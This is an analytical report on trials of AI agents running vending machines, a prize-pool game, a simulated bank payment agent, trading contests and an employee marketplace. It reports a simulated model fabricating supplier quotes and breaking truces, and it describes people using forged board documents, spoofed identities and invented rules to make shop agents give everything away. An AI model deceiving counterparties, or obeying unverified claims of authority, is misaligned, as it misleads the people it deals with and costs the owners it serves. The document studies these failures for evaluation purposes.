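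Andon Labs saw similar behaviour at the other offices where it had machines in 2025. On most days, people tried to trick each deployment's agent more than once. During the happy hour with the $1 Cybertruck, the agent also offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to let them pay the $1,000 bill out of the credit. Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000. But its seven machines had sold only a little over $14,000 of goods in total, so the customer could never have spent most of the credit.

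### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a vending machine run by an AI agent at the Wall Street Journal in mid-November 2025. The journalist Joanna Stern wrote the newspaper's account, which the Greek outlet To Vima republished. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own.

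The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from the first office shop. It kept to its rules while only a few people were in the Slack channel. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. One exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent over several hours, until it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another accused the agent of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and it cut every price to zero.

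Within days the agent had given away nearly all its stock. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live betta fish and bottles of wine, all of which it gave away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The journalists later returned the PlayStation, which may be why Slashdot's headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so a person probably had to approve the order too, and lenient supervision may explain some of the loss.

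After a week the organisers switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The new version rejected price cuts and special requests for a while. The journalist who had sent the 140 messages then forged company documents to show that the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again.

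The newer setup was harder to exploit, since fooling it took forged documents, while conversation alone had been enough before. The second agent was a weak safeguard because it had no better way than the first to tell whether the documents were real. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the trial, told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse and that the model in the machine had fewer guardrails than Anthropic's public models.

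### Freysa

Players of Freysa, the November 2024 game described earlier, had to pay for every attempt. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa* summarises the organisers' rules. The first message cost $10, and the price rose by 0.78% with each later message, up to $4,500. The prize pool started at $3,000 and received 70% of the fees. If 1,500 attempts passed without a winner, an end-of-game timer would start.

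According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, 195 players made 482 attempts, and the last one won $47,316.05. The fee had reached about $449 by then.

If the organisers had stopped the game one message earlier, the agent would have refused all 481 attempts, but a success rate of up to about 0.6% per attempt would still have been plausible. If every attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3/*n*. At the final prize, a 0.6% success rate would mean an average loss of almost $300 per message. Exploitability depends on the best attack, which could succeed more often than the average attempt.

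Freysa fits the textbook definition of exploitability more closely than any shop does, because the agent had only one valuable thing to protect and nothing to sell. A one-line program that refused every request would have protected the pool perfectly. The agent's instructions also forbade it to release the money, whatever anyone said, so it is hard to blame its failure on a conflict between caution and good service, as one might for an agent running a shop.

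The players as a group lost money. Their 482 messages cost about $53,000 according to the formula, or about $63,000 based on the reported prize, and both figures are more than the prize. The two estimates may differ partly because players paid in ether, whose dollar price moved during the week. A player sending the last message needed nearly a 1% chance of success to break even on average, but the actual rate over the whole game was about 0.2%. Only someone who thought they were much better than the typical challenger had a good financial reason to play near the end.

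### Skill, motive and cost

| Adversaries | Relevant skills | Likely motives | Cost per attempt | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees, 2025 | Familiarity with language models | Fun, cheap goods, finding faults | Their time | Many discounts, some free goods, a false election |
| Wall Street Journal journalists, late 2025 | Research, interviewing, knowledge of how companies work | Fun, free goods, a good story | Their time | All prices cut to zero, twice |
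| Freysa players, November 2024 | Unknown and probably mixed; the agent's prompt and code were public | Prize money | $10 to about $449 | One success in 482 attempts |

Each group faced a different agent with different defences, so these results don't show which group was the most skilled, but they suggest that free attempts matter a lot. Freysa's players sent an average of about two and a half messages each, so few can have learned much by trial and error. At Freysa's prices, even starting from the $10 fee, the journalist's 140 messages would have cost about $2,500, more than the machine's starting balance.

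Motive probably mattered too. The newsroom machine had no locks or sensors, so anyone who only wanted a free snack could have taken one. The journalists were mostly playing a game against the agent, and the company that supplied it encouraged them. The employees and journalists also had reasons to hold back, because they were dealing with colleagues or invited guests under their own names, whereas a thief would have kept the PlayStation. Anonymous customers out for money could therefore probably have caused much larger losses in both places, unless the organisers' checks had stopped them.

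### Why the agents gave way

After the second phase, Anthropic was more confident in its earlier diagnosis and wrote that it suspected training for helpfulness caused many of the problems. In its view, the agents made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs tried six models, some from OpenAI, and similarly described all of its agents as very sycophantic, meaning too eager to please.

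Helpfulness is a good explanation for the small giveaways. Andon Labs' agents gave discounts even when their instructions told them not to, so a lack of information about what the owner wanted doesn't explain the discounts. When staff or well-meaning customers reminded an agent of its profit goal, it often became more sensible. This suggests the agent understood the goal but gave it too little weight when someone asked for a favour.

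Missing information is a better explanation for the metal cubes sold below cost, since such losses became rarer once the agent could always see what it had paid. It doesn't explain why the agent gave cubes away, because an agent can know that this loses money without seeing what the cubes cost.

Weak memory probably also contributed, for example when the office agent brought back the discount codes it had just promised to scrap. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the newsroom agent's behaviour may have deteriorated as its context window, the text it can process at once, filled up with instructions and conversations. The agent's early strictness fits this account. But the number of people trying to trick it grew along with the amount of text, so the newsroom trial can't separate the two effects. Reminders of the profit goal don't settle whether memory was at fault either, because they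 would help a forgetful agent as much as an overly generous one.

The most serious episodes have more to do with unverified claims. In one office, people copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only users' names, so it could not tell the impostors from the real employee. No order went through, because a person still had to complete each purchase. The false vote, the invented company rule and the forged board documents also relied on claims that the agent did not check. If the documents had been real, even a ruthless manager might have been right to obey them.

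The agents in Project Vend could ask Andon Labs questions, and a suspicious manager would have done so before accepting an election result or closing the business. So part of the problem was that the agents didn't think to check, and training a model to take users at their word may contribute to that. Helpfulness and poor verification probably both contributed, helpfulness more to the discounts and poor verification more to the agents' acceptance of false claims of authority.

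A later model's behavior suggests that helpfulness training does not always make an agent give money away easily. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a 2026 simulation in which Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six arena runs. It also made up competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rival sellers. Anthropic trains Opus 5 as an assistant too, so something else, such as its other training or the way the simulation rewards profit, must have outweighed any tendency to please. But an agent that gives few refunds might still be fooled by a forged order from the board, particularly one that promised higher profits.

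A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between these explanations. The organisers could keep the model fixed and present the same false claims to several copies of the agent. One copy would have a reliable staff directory and a rule to confirm any claim of authority, another would start each day with its memory cleared, and a third would have stronger instructions to put profit first. In the real trials, the model, tools and instructions mostly changed together.

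### When attackers lose interest

A shop's losses to manipulation depend on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much each success costs the shop. If customers make 50 attempts a week, a tenth of them succeed, and each success costs $20, the shop loses $100 a week. If most customers get bored and the number of attempts falls to 10, the loss falls to $20, even though the agent is as easy to trick as before.

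Anthropic employees tested an AI agent that ran a shop in their office. Those who tired of pressing it for discounts at first moved on to other tricks. After many months, the company noticed that attempts of all kinds had slowed, as an AI-run shop had come to seem normal. Fewer attempts and better tools and procedures both helped the shop's accounts improve, but the accounts can't show how much each contributed.

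Anthropic sensibly responded by running the newsroom trial to find new attackers. Much the same combination of Sonnet 4.5 and a chief executive agent that was doing better in Anthropic's own offices gave everything away at the Journal within about two weeks. This supports the idea that the offices were calm partly because people there were bored. The comparison isn't perfect, because the newsroom was a new site with its own stock, staff and restocking arrangements.

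The same doubt applies to Lukas Petersson's remark to Fortune in June 2026 that the office machine had become boring. It would be boring if nobody tried to trick it any more, even if it could still be tricked. Andon Labs could help settle this by publishing the number of attempts each week alongside the losses. Its staff were already reading almost every customer conversation in 2025, so counting the attempts should not be difficult.

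### Tests of newer models

The 2026 evidence on how newer models handle determined customers comes mainly from a quiet shop and a simulated bank. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that a customer at Andon Market offered to make a YouTube video about the store in exchange for a discount, and that Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed to give the customer a free sweatshirt. When an NBC News reporter tried the same thing to get a candle, Luna refused.

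Giving away the sweatshirt may not have been a mistake. Shops often give away goods for publicity, and a popular video could be worth far more than a sweatshirt. The refusal may reflect better judgement or just normal variation in a model's answers. By September the shop had hardly any customers on at least one afternoon, so Luna may have faced few serious attempts to cheat it.

The other test used much newer models and far more attempts. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest, with real prizes totaling $6,500, in which people tried to make a payment agent at a simulated bank send money where its rules did not allow. Participants made 4,371 usable attempts in 1,128 sessions. Almost 98% of them came in the first week of March 2026, when the contest was open, so interest seems to have faded even faster than it did in Anthropic's offices.

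Nobody won the top prize of $5,000. But at that level a separate program blocked any forbidden payments by the agent, so the unclaimed prize is evidence more about the program than the model. Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, developed the blocking method.

Uchibeke then replayed the attempts against 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with and without the program. At the three levels where the rules allowed payments to only some recipients, the models without the program sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about one in 550. With the program, they made no such payments in 69,297 runs.

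The low figure of one in 550 probably understates how exploitable these models are, because the participants wrote their messages for a different agent and a replayed message can't adapt to the new model's answers. Of 2,809 attacks that Uchibeke compared across models, only 73 worked on any of them, and only one worked on as many as five. Someone attacking a new model directly could keep trying until they found an attack that worked on it.

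The average also hides large differences between attackers. Two of the 790 sessions produced half of the forbidden payments at those three levels, and a real thief would copy the methods from those two. To find out how much a thief could take, the organisers would have to let skilled people attack the current models live, with free attempts and prizes large enough to keep them interested after the first week.

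## Skill and luck in trading with real capital

An agent that trades on an exchange has no patient customers and no staff to cancel its worst orders, and its balance gives an exact score at any moment. But prices move a great deal for reasons unrelated to the agent. In the trials so far, these movements have been large enough to obscure almost any difference in skill between the models, though most of the agents clearly lost money.

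### Leverage and perpetual futures

In Alpha Arena's first season, six models traded perpetual futures on bitcoin and five other cryptocurrencies. A perpetual future is a contract that follows an asset's price and never expires. Traders take a long position if they expect the price to rise or a short position if they expect it to fall, and they put up only part of the position's value.

*Leverage* is the ratio of a position's value to the trader's own money. At fivefold leverage, a 1% rise in the price earns the holder of a long position 5%, and a 1% fall costs 5%. If the losses use up most of what the trader put in, the exchange closes the position, which traders call liquidation.

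Nof1 published the full record of one trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 19 October 2025, the model had about $10,259 in its account and bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position worth about $67,000, with leverage set to 20. It chose a profit target of $111,000 and a stop-loss of $106,361. A fall of less than 4%, to $103,972, would have triggered liquidation. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the software called the model 443 times, and it held each time. Bitcoin then reached the target and the position closed automatically. The 2.8% price rise earned about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account.

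Just before that exit, the account was worth about $12,300 and held positions worth about $91,000. All of them were bets on rising prices, and the big cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together. A 1% fall in all of their prices would have cost the account more than 7% of its value.

### Six accounts over 17 days

Every model received the same instructions and the same price and trading volume data, but no news. A model could open a position, hold it or close it, but could not add to it or reduce it. Nof1 said during the season that it did not expect any of the models to do well, and that early successes might be luck.

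Published accounts disagree about the final balances:

| Model | Balance reported by ForkLog | Balance implied by Protos' profits and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

The left-hand figures come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025), which credits them to Nof1's founder but adds that the contest's website showed worse results. The other figures are derived from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. For GPT-5, the lower balance is probably right. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports a loss of more than 62%, and 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026)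 gives 62.66%, whereas ForkLog's balance would mean a loss of only 59%. On the Protos figures, the six accounts together lost 28% of their $60,000.

The ranking depended heavily on when the contest ended. After nine days DeepSeek had $22,031 and Qwen had $18,014, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. DeepSeek then lost more than half of its account and finished with a gain of less than 5%.

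The result also depended on very few trades. Protos gives win rates between 25% and 30% for all six models, so the winners differed from the losers more in how much they gained or lost per trade than in how often they were right. 新浪网 counts 43 trades by Qwen, so about a dozen profitable ones determined the season's outcome.

### How far luck can move an account

The *volatility* of an asset is the standard deviation of its returns, usually over a year. In a bell curve, about two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average. Random price changes partly cancel each other out over time, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the period. Suppose that the coins had an annual volatility of 60% and that an account held positions worth five times its value throughout. Its standard deviation over 17 days would be:

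5 × 60% × √(17/365) ≈ 65%

Qwen and GPT-5 finished 85 percentage points apart. The difference between two independent accounts has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single account, or about 92 points here, so a gap of 85 would be unremarkable even between two models chosen before the season started. Qwen and GPT-5 were chosen afterwards, as the best and worst of six. The expected gap between first and last among six unskilled accounts is about 2.5 times the standard deviation of a single account, or more than 160 points.

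This calculation is rough, because an account can't lose more than its full balance, most models spent some time out of the market, and accounts that hold the same coins move together. The assumption about leverage matters most, because lower leverage leaves less room for luck. Still, six unskilled, independent accounts would have had at least a 5% chance of finishing 85 or more points apart unless their average leverage was below about 1.6. In the example above, Claude's account had leverage of more than seven. The models may well have differed in skill, but their final balances aren't enough to establish that.

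A longer contest would help only slowly. The usual yardstick is the *Sharpe ratio*, which is a strategy's average return above the return on safe assets, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. If a strategy earns an average excess return of μ a year with volatility σ, then over *T* years it should earn about μ*T*, with a standard deviation of σ√*T*. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the expected *t*-statistic, which measures how clearly a result stands out from zero:

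*t* = (μ/σ) × √*T* = Sharpe ratio × √*T*

Researchers commonly look for a *t*-statistic of about 2, which an unskilled strategy exceeds by luck about once in 40 tries. A strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, which would please most fund managers, needs four years for its expected *t*-statistic to reach 2. Because actual results vary around the expected value, the strategy has only an even chance of reaching 2 in four years and needs about eight years for an 80% chance. Over 17 days, its expected *t*-statistic is 0.2. A model would need a Sharpe ratio above 9 to have an expected *t*-statistic of 2 in 17 days.

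AI companies replace their models long before four years are up, so profit alone will rarely be enough to show whether a particular model can trade. Nof1 allowed leverage partly because it speeds up outcomes and therefore feedback. Leverage makes an account grow or shrink faster, but it multiplies μ and σ by the same amount, so *t* doesn't change. More independent bets would help much more because luck averages out across them, but six cryptocurrencies that mostly move together provide few such bets.

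### The best of 32 accounts

Nof1 started its second round, season 1.5, on 19 November 2025. According to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025), Nof1 put $320,000 into four contests between eight models. One contest gave the models market news and a memory, another emphasised protecting their capital, a third showed them their rivals' results, and the last required high leverage on every trade. The money was real, but the "US stocks" were synthetic tokens that tracked companies such as Tesla and Nvidia. These tokens differ from ordinary shares in liquidity and settlement rules, according to 新浪网.

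The 32 accounts lost about a third of their capital in two weeks, and only six made a profit. The best performance came in the contest where models could see their rivals' results, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor. 新浪网 reports that Grok 4.20 gained 34.59% in that contest with 158 trades. Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same prompt.

If 32 strategies are independent and have no skill, each has about a 2.3% chance of a *t*-statistic above 2. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.977³², or about 52%. An organiser who runs 32 such accounts and announces the best one will therefore have an apparently significant winner more often than not.

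Luck alone could explain the season's best result, a gain of 35% by one of Grok's accounts. If returns followed a bell curve centred on a loss of a third and just wide enough for 6 of 32 accounts to finish above zero, their standard deviation would be about 38 points. The best of 32 independent draws from that curve would gain roughly 44% on average, slightly more than Grok's account did. The accounts were not really independent, because each of the eight models ran four of them in the same fortnight, but a gain of 35% would still be quite ordinary with fewer draws.

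Grok 4.20's average over all four contests is more impressive. It gained 12.11%, while the other seven models lost about 40% on average. Luck would produce a leader that far ahead about one time in 16 if Grok's four accounts were independent, but more than half the time if they mostly rose and fell together. The same company's model also did relatively well in Prediction Arena, described below, but lost money.

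Having a winner is little evidence of skill in other contests too. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 such contests. According to ThinkAdvisor, every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. If the median model were as likely to make money as to lose it, it would make money in two or fewer of 11 contests about 3% of the time. The contests overlap in their models and dates, so the true figure is higher. Still, the evidence that a typical agent loses money is much stronger than the evidence that any particular agent is skilled.

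Season 2 had not started by 27 November 2026, according to 新浪网. Nof1 plans a longer contest that includes some of its own models, and wants to compare the agents with simple strategies such as buying and holding. The first season had no such comparison, not even with holding bitcoin over the same days.

### Fifty-seven days on prediction markets

Prediction markets should offer more independent bets, because they cover unrelated subjects such as the temperature in New York and the winners of the Oscars. Zhang and colleagues gave six models access to 29 series of markets on Kalshi, including markets on both of these subjects. Depending on the model, between 71% and 97% of the positions the agents held until the outcome was known were on the weather. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the trial worked largely as a test of weather forecasting.

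All six models lost money. The table splits their returns at 14 February 2026, the date Zhang and colleagues use to divide the trial. The figures for the later period are calculated from the other two columns of returns.

| Model | 12 January to 14 February | 14 February to 9 March | Whole trial | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | 361 |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | 424 |
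| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | 452 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | 886 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | 664 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | 129 |

In the later period taken alone, the order of the models almost reversed. The two that had lost the most now lost the least, and the February leader came fifth. The same two models were still at the bottom of the final standings in March, as they had been in February, because the totals include their early losses. A lasting difference in skill would normally produce a similar order in both periods. With only six models, the reversal could be chance, or the early losers may have been betting less by then.

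Grok 4.20's own returns varied just as widely. It gained 10.9% in a 23-day run before the trial began. On 6 February it was up 15.5%, after 17 straight days of correct predictions about weather and financial markets, but by 9 March it was down 20%. In its worst session, on 11 February, it lost 9% of the account within about five hours because several related bets, which don't count as separate observations, failed together.

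Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread of returns to systematic differences in accuracy and discipline rather than luck, but they report no significance tests. A contract priced at 50 cents pays either $1 or nothing, so its profit has a standard deviation of 50 cents. An agent with an edge of 5 cents per contract therefore needs 400 independent bets to reach a *t*-statistic of 2, because 5 ÷ (50/√400) = 2. The six models held 700 positions to settlement, about 117 each, which is enough to detect an edge of about 9 cents. At the rate they traded, one model would take about six and a half months to make 400 bets.

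The published win rates don't show whether a model traded with skill, because profit also depends on the price paid. A buyer who pays 20 cents for a contract worth $1 if it wins makes money with a 30% win rate, but at 90 cents even an 80% win rate loses money. On Polymarket, where the same six models also traded with real money, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions and lost 1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost only 0.09%. Zhang and colleagues single out Grok's win rate as the highest in the study, but Grok made only 18 trades on Polymarket, so the rate must come from five wins in seven settled positions or ten in fourteen. A fair coin would do at least that well 23% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second.

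Models that did more research did no better, but the sample is again small. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance, so research might matter quite a lot without showing up here. The result is still a reason not to assume that an agent that runs more searches makes better decisions.

The comparison between the two exchanges appears to contain an error. Zhang and colleagues report average returns of −22.6% on Kalshi and −1.1% on Polymarket, both for 9 February to 9 March. The Polymarket figure fits those dates, but the Kalshi figure is hard to reconcile with the study's other numbers. The average Kalshi account held about $8,620 on 14 February and $7,605 on 9 March. A 22.6% loss since 9 February would mean that it started at about $9,800 and lost some $1,200 in the first five days, although two of the six models were already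 far behind by then. The Kalshi figure is much closer to the average loss since 12 January, which works out at 24%.

From 14 February to 9 March, the average Kalshi account fell by about 12%. The gap between the exchanges is therefore real but probably only about half as large as reported. Some of the remaining gap may be due to lower activity on Polymarket, where the models made about 17 trades a day, compared with 51 on Kalshi.

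### Orders that always fill

On 6 March four newer models joined Prediction Arena with simulated money. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% in three days on Polymarket, the best return of any model on either exchange. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06% over the same three days. Both results are weak evidence of trading ability because the period was so short, and the gain is even weaker evidence because simulated orders always go through.

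Live orders are more likely to fail when the trade would have been profitable, a problem known as adverse selection. Suppose a contract is offered at 50 cents and is equally likely to be worth 40 or 60. If it is worth 60, a better-informed trader will usually buy it first, and the agent's order fails. If it is worth 40, better-informed traders don't want it, so the agent's order goes through. A simulation that fills both orders shows an average profit of zero, but the live account loses 10 cents on most of the orders that go through.

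This effect is probably stronger for slow traders. The agents in Prediction Arena acted every 15 to 45 minutes on prices collected at the start of each cycle, so other traders had time to take the best offers first. The trial can't show how much this cost the agents, because no model traded both live and on paper. Running two copies of one model side by side, one live and one on paper, would give an estimate and require no new software.

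### Later trials and their money

Newer contests have larger accounts, though the money isn't always real. The largest accounts are in Agentic Trader. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reported in July 2026 that ten models started with $100,000 each and traded currencies, precious metals and a stock index for six weeks from April. The school describes this as live trading on live market data but does not say that the money was real, so it is safer to treat it as paper trading. Returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek. The winner is slightly unclear because the school names Qwen as the strongest model in one place and Kimi K2.5 in another.

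In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave each model $10,000 in simulated capital. Over seven weeks from 19 November 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%, while the S&P 500 rose by about 4.3%. The researchers conclude that models with high scores on general benchmarks can still be poor investors. They attribute this to the models' tendency to repeat the market's consensus and their failure to connect pieces of information.

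Both diagnoses could be right, but seven weeks of returns give little reason to look for an explanation beyond luck. If each account had an annual volatility of 25%, the difference between the returns of two independent accounts would have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points over that period. DeepSeek and GPT-5 finished 15 points apart, slightly more than one standard deviation. The comparison with human experts is weaker still, because it uses only two funds associated with well-known investors, which gained about 10% and 8%.

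DeepSeek's record shows how unreliable such rankings are. One version of the model came second in Alpha Arena, another came first in the contest run by Jiang and colleagues, and a third came last in Hong Kong. Qwen did better, winning Alpha Arena's opening season and coming first or second in Hong Kong, although those two contests also used different versions of it.

Most real-money trials have been short and involved few accounts. DX Terminal Pro had thousands of accounts, but it can't be used to rank models because all its agents ran on the same model. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, writes in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that results so far are "indistinguishable from random". He also expects anyone who finds a working method to keep quiet about it.

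### Habits that show up before profits do

Some differences between the models are visible within days. In the first season of Alpha Arena, Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38. If trades arrived at random at a steady rate, the standard deviation of a count would be roughly its square root, so the gap of 200 would be about 12 standard deviations. Trades come in clusters, which makes the counts noisier, but the gap would still be clear if the noise were several times larger. By contrast, the gap in returns between first and last place was less than one standard deviation.

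A model's preference for long or short positions also becomes clear after relatively few trades. A model with no preference that made 38 trades would take about 19 short positions, give or take three. Nof1 found that Claude almost never went short in the live season or the earlier test runs, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. Runs of similar trades during a rising market could exaggerate the preference, but the pattern carried over into the stock contests, where Bloomberg reports that Claude still mostly bet on rising prices and Gemini was still willing to bet on falling ones.

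Position size was also consistent. Nof1 found that Qwen took the largest positions, often several times those of GPT-5 and Gemini. Fees reported by Protos support this. Qwen paid $1,654 on 43 trades and Gemini paid $1,331 on 238, so if both paid the same rate, Qwen's average trade was about seven times as large as Gemini's.

A model's trade count doesn't seem to be a fixed trait. Qwen went from 43 trades in the first season to 1,418 in one two-week contest a month later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 traded little in Alpha Arena, while Claude Opus 4.5 traded more than any other model in Prediction Arena. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most consistent. It made the fewest trades of the six models on Kalshi and only about 200 in Hong Kong, where three other models made more than 1,000. Nof1 also found its models highly sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so these habits depend on both the model and its instructions.

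A preference for long positions makes money in a rising market and loses it in a falling one, so it isn't evidence of skill. A better measure of competence is whether a model follows the plan it wrote when it opened a position. In test runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped its exit plans and closed early more often than the other models did. Another measure is whether a model's stated confidence matches how well it trades, because a model that can't identify its good trades can't sensibly decide how much to put on each. Qwen usually reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but Nof1 found no apparent connection between confidence and trading performance.

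Forecasts are another measure of skill, and their results accumulate faster than profit. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha runs a benchmark in which models predict whether analysts' earnings estimates will go up or down. ThinkAdvisor reported that ChatGPT got the direction right 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025. A correct forecast doesn't guarantee a profitable trade, since the price may already reflect it, but a quarter can supply far more forecasts than it can leveraged bets on six coins.

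### What a loss to fees and spreads shows

Before fees, trading perpetual futures is a zero-sum game, because every long position has a matching short one. After fees, the average trader loses slightly. An agent that loses only what it pays in fees has therefore done no worse than average, and other traders have not necessarily outwitted it.

Fees explain only part of the losses in Alpha Arena. Gemini lost $5,671, and without its $1,331 in fees it would still have lost $4,340. Qwen paid more in fees than Gemini and won. 新浪网 attributes Gemini's decline to both trading costs and wrong guesses about price direction, and these figures suggest that direction mattered more.

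On prediction markets the main cost is often the spread, the gap between the price at which an agent can buy and the price at which it can sell. Zhang and colleagues put it at 2 to 5 cents on many contracts. An agent that buys at 50 cents and can sell at only 48 loses 4%. If it did this with its whole account six times, it would lose about 22%, even if it made no bad forecasts. The average account in Prediction Arena lost only slightly more than that. The agents there closed most of their positions before the outcome was known, so they often paid part of the spread when they sold as well as when they bought.

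Part of the spread compensates the people who quote prices for their losses to better-informed traders. An agent with only public information pays this part on every trade and gets nothing back. Comparing the agent with a random trader that makes the same number of trades of the same size is one way to test whether poor choices also contributed to its losses. If the agent loses about as much as the random trader, its choices added nothing, and costs explain the loss. If it loses more, its decisions made things worse, possibly because other traders could take advantage of them.

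The agents chose how often to trade. In Nof1's early test runs, they took quick, tiny profits that fees wiped out, and Nof1 had to change the prompt to demand fewer and larger positions with explicit exit plans. An agent can avoid this mistake by comparing profits with fees, without predicting what anyone else will do, so the mistake is better evidence of poor judgement than of strategic weakness. The strategic failing is to keep trading without considering why the other party accepts the price.

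An agent could have avoided these losses by not trading. Holding cash would have beaten four of the six models in Alpha Arena's first season, 26 of the 32 accounts in season 1.5, and all six models on Kalshi. The organisers are partly to blame, particularly in the contest that required high leverage on every trade. But the models in Prediction Arena had instructions to trade only when they expected a profit, so those that kept losing were overestimating the accuracy of their forecasts. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best real-money result on Polymarket, where it broke even because it never traded. It may have judged that it had no advantage over the market, or it may never have found anything to buy.

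## Relative bargaining strength in a real marketplace

The trading contests gave each model a single account, so nobody could separate the model's skill from the luck of the coins it held. Anthropic largely avoided this problem in Project Deal, its December 2025 market for employees' belongings, by running the same market four times and randomly assigning the models to employees. The results, published in April 2026, are good evidence that a stronger model gets its user better prices, although nobody exchanged any goods in the two markets that compared stronger and weaker models.

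### Four copies of one market

Claude first interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. Each participant had $100 to spend. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each of them a gift card worth $100 plus what they had earned from sales, minus what they had spent, so participants kept any money their agents saved.

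The agents traded in Slack channels. Software picked them at random, one at a time, and the chosen agent could list an item, bid on someone else's or close a deal. Nobody could intervene or approve a price, an arrangement Anthropic doesn't recommend outside an experiment.

In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Anthropic honoured the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, that agents made in one of the all-Opus markets. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

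The second all-Opus market had more trade than the first, although the people, belongings, instructions and model were the same. Deal counts that the blogger dgallitelli reports from Anthropic's technical appendix, combined with the published totals, imply 232 deals in the second market, a quarter more than in the first. Staff could watch only one of the two markets on Slack, but they couldn't intervene in either, so most of the gap is probably chance. A single market would therefore have been a poor guide to how much the choice of model matters.

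### Comparing people with themselves

A participant with a good snowboard to sell will do better than one with a box of old cables, whichever model represents them. Random assignment evens out such differences on average. Anthropic also compared each person's results in one mixed market with their results in the other.

Suppose that the number of deals a person makes in a market is

*a* + *m* + *βx* + chance

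where *a* reflects the person's belongings and instructions, *m* is how lively that market is, and *x* is 1 for Opus and 0 for Haiku. The effect of the model is *β*. For someone who had Opus in the first mixed market and Haiku in the second, the difference between the two results is (*m*₁ − *m*₂) + *β*, plus chance. For someone who had them the other way round, it is (*m*₁ − *m*₂) − *β*. The term *a* has dropped out of both. Subtracting the second group's average from the first group's and halving the answer leaves *β*.

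Estimates of *β* depend mostly on people whose model changed between the two markets, and an even draw would produce about 35 of them. That sample is small, but it can be used to isolate the effect of the model. The office shop's results can't be used this way, because Anthropic changed the shop's model, tools and instructions over the same months.

The agents shared a market, so if an Opus agent bought a lamp, no other agent could. Some of Opus's extra deals may therefore have come at the expense of Haiku users. The all-Opus markets averaged 209 deals and the mixed ones 182, which suggests that stronger agents may also create some new trade. But two markets meant to be identical differed by 46 deals, so the difference between the averages could easily be chance.

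### What the stronger model was worth

Anthropic published an estimate and a p-value for each effect. A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if there were no effect. The rough ranges below follow from these two numbers.

| Comparison | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku: deals per person | +2.07 | +0.8 to +3.3 |
| Opus as seller: price of the same item | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
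| Opus as buyer: price of the same item | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Opus as seller: chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
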